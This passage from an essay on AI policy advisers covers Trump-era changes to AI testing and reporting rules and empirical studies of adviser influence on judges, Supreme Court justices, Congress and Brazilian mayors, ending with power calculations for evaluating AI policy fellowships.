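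The absence of AI-risk researchers from the White House plausibly explains what happened to the reporting rules. It is a weaker explanation for the policy on testing, where the two administrations differed less than their speeches suggest. Biden's officials had not forced companies to hand over their models either, and the institute's early access was voluntary from the start.

The cut from 90 days to 30 is easier to trace to individuals. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) puts less than two weeks between the cancelled ceremony and the signing. The president, the agencies and the model that had alarmed them did not change in that time, and the main known event was the lobbying. The clause against licensing also addresses Sacks's objection, although it may already have been in the May draft. Sacks had left his post as AI adviser by then, and Musk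 and Zuckerberg were running companies that develop AI, so some of the clearest personal influence in this episode came from people outside government.

Later in June, the administration showed that it was willing to compel AI companies. Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company's Fable and Mythos models to go offline. Axios called the result in effect a licensing regime that could spread to other companies. The White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos.

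Trump's officials seem to have disliked a standing rule for the whole industry more than government control itself. Alstott and Matheny had recommended rules that would cover any developer above a threshold, so that companies would know in advance what they had to do. The officials kept the general rule weak and made decisions about one company as problems arose. Their quarrel with Anthropic makes it hard to know whether they would have treated another developer the same way.

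Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June, and Thomas Lind, head of policy for the National Cyber Director, was also leaving that summer. Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, was expected to continue Sacks and Krishnan's work. If the voluntary system becomes compulsory while Trump is still president, and without another development like Mythos, the loss of these advisers will be a much more convincing explanation than if the change comes after the next election.

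## Studies that separate the effect of people from selection

Only one president is in office at a time and only a few people advise him on AI, so it is hard to tell how much any one adviser affected a policy. Influence is easier to study in courts and legislatures, where hundreds of judges and legislators make thousands of recorded decisions. Sometimes an accident of timing or an administrative rule partly determines who gets to influence them, and economists and political scientists have used such cases to estimate the effect. Their studies are not about AI or nuclear weapons, but they give some idea of how much an adviser or a briefing can change decisions.

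### An economics course for judges

In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne started an economics course for federal judges, usually at a beachside hotel. It lasted three weeks at first and later two. Businesses and conservative foundations paid for it, and the teachers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. Almost half of all federal judges had taken the course by the time it ended in the late 1990s. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2026) examines whether judges decided cases differently after taking the course.

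In the course, as in a placement fellowship, donors with an interest in policy paid for experts to spend time with officials, but the organisers didn't choose the officials. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) explain in the full manuscript of their study that Manne invited every federal judge and admitted whoever applied first, partly to avoid accusations of recruiting judges for his contributors. From 1977 until the late 1980s, more judges applied than the course could take, and late applicants had to wait for another session. The year a judge attended therefore depended partly on luck.

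Judges still decided whether to apply, and those who never did were different from the start. Ash and colleagues left them out of the main analysis and compared judges who had just taken the course with judges on the same court who took it in other years, so everyone in the comparison wanted to attend at some point.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares two changes. Imagine that a judge votes against government agencies in 40 per cent of cases before the course and 60 per cent afterwards. Over the same years, colleagues who attend at another time go from 45 to 50 per cent. Something was moving the whole court by about 5 points, perhaps a new precedent, so the estimate for the course is what remains:

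(60 − 40) − (50 − 45) = 15 percentage points

The method compares each judge with his or her own past, which removes the effect of party, upbringing and anything else that stays constant. It gives a wrong estimate if the judges who attended would have diverged from their colleagues anyway.

A judge could also seem to change because the cases changed. Federal appeals courts assign most cases to panels of three judges more or less at random, so judges on the same court in the same year receive a similar mix of cases. Earlier researchers had found that assignment was not properly random in four courts, but the main results held when Ash and colleagues dropped those four.

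### What changed after the course

To measure economics language, Ash and colleagues started with eleven terms that another scholar had used to identify articles on law and economics, such as "externalities", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". Judges seldom use these terms, so a simple count would have been zero for most opinions. The researchers instead used word embeddings, which place each word in a mathematical space according to the words that tend to appear near it. "Markets", for example, is closer to "economics" than "constitution" is. They then calculated how close each whole opinion was to the economics terms. An opinion in which a judge weighed costs against benefits could therefore score highly without containing any of the eleven.

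They applied this to about 200,000 appeals cases from 1970 to 2005, and also studied about a million criminal sentences from the lower courts. The table gives their main estimates. A standard deviation measures the usual spread between opinions. An estimate about twice its standard error or larger is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

| Outcome | Change after the course | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
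| Economics language, within about six years | 0.36 standard deviations | 0.13 |
| The same, before 1987 only | 0.47 standard deviations | 0.18 |
| Economics language, all later years | 0.03 standard deviations | 0.10 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | 16 percentage points | 7 |
| Prison sentences, all crimes | 6 percentage points | 3 |
| Prison sentences, crimes other than drug crimes | 8 percentage points | 3 |
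| Prison sentences, drug crimes | 5 percentage points | 5 |

The details suggest that the judges were responding to what they had been taught. Their opinions used more economic concepts, but not more statistics or more of the general style of law journals. The effect on language was largest in the early years, when economic analysis was still new to most lawyers. The two sentencing estimates are too imprecise to show that judges treated drug crimes differently, though the smaller estimate for drug crimes would also fit what they were taught, because Friedman used to open his lectures with the case for legalising drugs.

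The effect on language seems to disappear over time, but the study provides little evidence about the long run because the comparison judges eventually took the course too.

### What Ash and colleagues cannot rule out

The result for regulators is the most relevant to policy, but it also has the most worrying flaw. In most versions of the analysis, judges had already begun to vote against the agencies more often in the three years before they took the course. Some may have applied because their views were changing. First-come admission doesn't prevent this, since a judge newly enthusiastic about free markets might apply sooner. The earlier shift disappears under several reasonable adjustments, such as allowing for how many colleagues had already attended, but Ash and colleagues say they cannot fully rule it out.

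The results for language and regulators also depend on giving each judge equal weight in each year. Neither result holds when every case counts equally, which gives busy courts and years more weight. The size of the effect on regulators is puzzling too, because the manuscript puts the average rate of votes against these agencies at 87 per cent, and a rise of 16 points would take it above 100. Either the judges in the comparison started well below the average, or something is wrong with the label.

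Some of the broader claims have even weaker support. The abstract of an earlier version, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022), listed more lenient antitrust rulings among the effects. But that manuscript had only about 100 antitrust cases for the years around attendance and mostly found no clear effect, and the published abstract omits antitrust. The manuscript also estimates that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in conservative voting by judges between the 1970s and the early 2000s, but that calculation uses an effect of 5 points with a standard error of 7, so the true figure could easily be zero.

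Even if the course changed the judges, the lectures may not have been the only cause. The organisers kept sending the judges material and inviting them to events. Judges who had attended may also have met professors who recommended like-minded clerks.

The closest parallel in McNamara's Pentagon is Kaufmann's counterforce briefing, except that Hitch and Enthoven had picked him to give it. Analysts in an official's own office have far more time to persuade than a lecturer has in two weeks, so their effect could be larger. But the study also counts against the idea that experts need government posts to influence officials, because the judges seem to have learned from Friedman even though he had no job in the courts.

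### Clerks and congressional staff

Supreme Court clerks, who serve for one year, are more like McNamara's analysts, because each justice has only about four and chooses them personally. A conservative justice tends to hire conservative clerks, so their agreement doesn't show that the clerks influenced the justice.

Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019), in *Legal Rasputins*, separated clerks' influence from selection by relying on the fact that justices usually hire clerks well before they start work. A justice who hires in 2014 for the following year can only go by the views he holds in 2014. If his new clerks are more conservative than the last group, and his votes shift to the right in the year they arrive, his earlier views can't easily explain the shift. The researchers had to assume that justices don't foresee changes in their own opinions and hire to match.

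A study of US Supreme Court votes cast between 1960 and 2009 estimated the politics of 72 per cent of the 1,599 clerks from their political donations. When a justice's clerks were one standard deviation more conservative, the justice's share of conservative votes rose by about 1 percentage point. A justice would cast about 4 per cent more conservative votes in the year with their most conservative clerks than in the year with their most liberal ones.

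The difference was much larger in important cases, at 17 per cent in those that reached the front page of the New York Times and 22 per cent in those that experts judged legally significant. If justices were leaving dull cases to their clerks, the clerks should have had most influence over minor ones, so Bonica and colleagues concluded that clerks mainly persuade. They also found no clear link between a justice's votes and the politics of the clerks who served in the two terms before or the two terms after.

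The study's main weakness is its measure of the clerks' politics. Very few clerks had donated before they worked at the court, so the measure relies mostly on later donations. A year with a persuasive justice might change a clerk's politics, and the study would then overstate the clerks' influence on the justices. The clerks missing from the data probably make the estimate too low. In a simulation, Bonica and colleagues found that with this much missing data, an effect of about 2 points would look like 1 point.

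This study comes close to the replacement test, since one group of clerks takes over from another while the justice stays. It may understate what expert advisers can do, because a justice knows far more law than a recent graduate, while McNamara knew less about nuclear strategy than Kaufmann did. But a clerk's general leaning affects many yes-or-no votes a little, and historians could never detect an effect of 1 or 2 points in a single official's decision about a war plan or chip exports.

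The evidence from Congress is weaker. In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) studied members from 1997 to 2010 who had employed the same aide within the current or previous two Congresses. If aides carry ideas and habits with them, these members should resemble each other more than their party, district and other characteristics would predict.

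Members linked by senior aides resembled each other slightly in legislative effectiveness, a score that measures how far their bills get. When the average score of the members linked to an office was one point higher, that office's own score was 0.043 points higher. For voting records the figure was 0.028, and Montgomery and Nyhan found it only when they included policy aides as well as senior ones. That would fit the division of work in an office, where policy aides deal with the hundreds of votes and senior aides negotiate over bills.

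Montgomery and Nyhan tested for selection by looking at aides who had not moved yet. An aide who will join another office in two years can't have brought anything to it yet, so any resemblance between the two offices must have another cause. The estimate for these future moves was 0.027, more than half the original estimate of 0.043 for actual moves, and was too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the original estimate. A test using junior aides gave a similarly unclear result for voting. Shalizi and Thomas showed that network data of this kind generally cannot separate influence from likeness, and these placebo tests don't solve that problem.

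The aides in the study also differed from placement fellows. Most moved within one party, and fewer than 50 of nearly 13,000 crossed between the parties. A fellow comes from outside Congress, often with a speciality nobody in the office shares, and might have more effect on the office or be easier to ignore.

### What access is worth

An adviser's contacts can also matter. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by 24 per cent and stayed lower for a long time. The fall was larger when the departing senator was more senior.

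When the senator left, the lobbyists lost a person who would take their calls but knew as much about policy as before, so the fall in revenue is a good measure of what clients were willing to pay for access. It doesn't show whether the senator ever voted differently as a result, and clients may have overestimated what the access would get them.

The finding bears on RAND's part in the 2023 executive order because Alstott and Matheny had recently worked with White House staff. If their access depended on those colleagues, it should have dropped sharply in January 2025, when most of them left. RAND's knowledge of computing clusters would not have changed. A record of RAND's meetings with officials before and after that date could therefore help distinguish demand for its expertise from the effect of personal connections.

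### Research findings for Brazilian mayors

The only randomised experiment among these studies tested the effect of information without a new member of staff. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a Brazilian association of local governments at its 2016 convention for mayors. They invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research into reminder letters for taxpayers. Several trials had shown that such letters lead more people to pay. The mayors also took home a printed summary.

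Interviewers phoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. About 32 per cent of the uninvited municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised this by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 5, so the result is only just strong enough to take seriously. Since 38 per cent of invited mayors came, an invitation raised the use of reminders by about 4 points on average. Answers from local tax officials showed much the same effect, which makes it less likely that the mayors were trying to please the researchers.

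In a separate experiment, the same team offered local officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes. Many were willing to give up tickets in a prize lottery to see the results. Most changed their estimates after reading them, giving more weight to larger studies, but about a quarter didn't.

The experiment with the mayors is the best evidence here for the influence of documents, but the treatment also included a presenter who explained the findings and answered questions, as RAND's analysts did when they briefed the Air Force on its bases. No group of mayors heard the recommendation without the research behind it, so a confident speaker with no evidence might have been just as persuasive.

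Reminder letters are cheap, hardly anyone objects to them, and mayors could order them without asking anybody else. A talk and a leaflet might be enough for a policy nobody opposes. McNamara had similar authority over his department, but the Joint Chiefs fought him over the war plan for months, and he needed people who could answer their objections. The 2022 chip controls had to get through four departments. Chhabra's job was to get those departments to cooperate, and a leaflet would not have been enough for that.

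### Two ways to study AI policy fellows

Researchers could study placement fellowships directly instead of relying on analogies, but Horizon would have to share some of its records.

Researchers could compare the applicants Horizon only just accepted with those it only just rejected. Judges can rarely tell the 27th candidate from the 28th with confidence, so the two groups should be alike in ability and beliefs. Better still, Horizon could draw lots among the candidates near the line. Researchers could then check who was working on AI policy in government three years later.

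Comparing accepted and rejected applicants would show how the fellowship affects a person's career, but not much about how it affects policy, because a rejected applicant might reach the same office through TechCongress and an accepted one might go to a think tank.

Comparing offices would answer the policy question more directly. According to Rutgers, Horizon selects its fellows first and then helps them match with a host. Some offices presumably ask for a fellow at that stage and don't get one. Researchers could pair each office that got a fellow with one that asked but didn't get one, from the same party and with similar committee work and a similar record on AI. They would then compare changes in the two groups, as Ash and colleagues did with judges.

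Pairing can't correct for everything, because fellows and offices choose each other. If two offices want the same fellow and the fellow has no preference, a coin toss could decide the placement. The office that lost the toss would be an excellent comparison for the one that won.

For congressional offices, the main outcome could be whether the member sponsors or cosponsors a bill containing at least one provision from a fixed list within two years. The researchers should write the list before the placements begin, from proposals that the fellows and their circle have already published. Whoever reads the bills should not know which offices had fellows. A few other measures would help:

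- how closely the member's speeches and hearing questions resemble the fellow's earlier writing;
- what the member does on subjects the fellow doesn't work on, which should not change;
- whether an office without a fellow hired someone else, borrowed a specialist or did without.

Agencies don't introduce bills, so researchers would have to analyse them separately, using draft rules and guidance.

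Fellows may also influence the comparison offices by circulating proposals, as Alstott did with his licensing plan. If both groups of offices receive the same documents, the study estimates what the person adds once the document exists, or Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) in the earlier notation. The third measure would show whether "person absent" meant that a runner-up filled the position or that it stayed vacant.

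### How many fellows it would take

The small number of fellows makes it difficult to separate their effect from selection. Horizon's 2025 cohort, its largest up to then, had 27 fellows, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) puts the total at more than 100 fellows and alumni, and many of them went to think tanks.

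A standard formula gives the number of offices needed in each group. Let p₁ be the share of comparison offices that back a listed provision, and p₂ the share of offices with a fellow. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

If 30 per cent of comparison offices back such a provision and a fellow raises this to 40 per cent, then

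n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353.

The study would need about 353 offices with a fellow and another 353 without, but Congress has only 535 voting members. Placing 353 fellows at 27 a year would also take 13 years.

The table shows the smallest effect that a study of a given size could reliably detect, again from a baseline of 30 per cent. The first row assumes that a third of a cohort of 27 goes to government offices, as in Horizon's first group. The figures for the smallest groups are rough.

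| Offices with a fellow | Comparison offices | Smallest detectable increase |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 55 points |
| 27 | 27 | 36 points |
| 27 | 108 | 29 points |
| 100 | 100 | 19 points |
| 353 | 353 | 10 points |

A study of one cohort could therefore detect only a very large effect. Detecting the eight-point effect in the earlier empty-desk example would take about 600 offices in each group, and detecting the one-point effect over a like-minded runner-up would take more than 38,000 in each. A small study that found no effect would be very weak evidence, so both critics and supporters of the fellowships should be wary of citing one.

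The study of applicants has the same problem. If 14 of the 27 accepted fellows were close to the cutoff, researchers could compare them with the 14 applicants who just missed it. If 40 per cent of the near misses ended up in government AI policy anyway, about 85 per cent of the fellows would have to do so for the study to detect the fellowship's effect reliably.

Language is more promising, because every speech and hearing question adds information. With 27 offices in each group, the smallest difference a study could detect between offices would be about 0.76 standard deviations. Montgomery and Nyhan report that members' effectiveness scores in one Congress correlate at 0.54 with their scores in the next. If language were equally stable, adjusting for each office's earlier record would lower the detectable difference to 0.64, which is still larger than the main estimates for judges' language.

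To detect an effect of 0.36, like the one on judges' language, the study would need about 90 offices in each group. That would take four cohorts if every fellow went to a government office, or ten if only a third did. The comparison is rough because the effect on judges is relative to the spread between judicial opinions, while the study's effect would be relative to the spread between offices.

Researchers could also measure a rarer outcome. Hardly any office would independently propose a rule for synthetic DNA longer than 50 base pairs, one of Alstott's suggestions to the Senate. If 2 per cent of comparison offices and 20 per cent of offices with a fellow backed a provision that specific, about 44 offices in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Two full cohorts could supply them. Offices should also keep their dated drafts so that researchers could check who had added such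 a provision.
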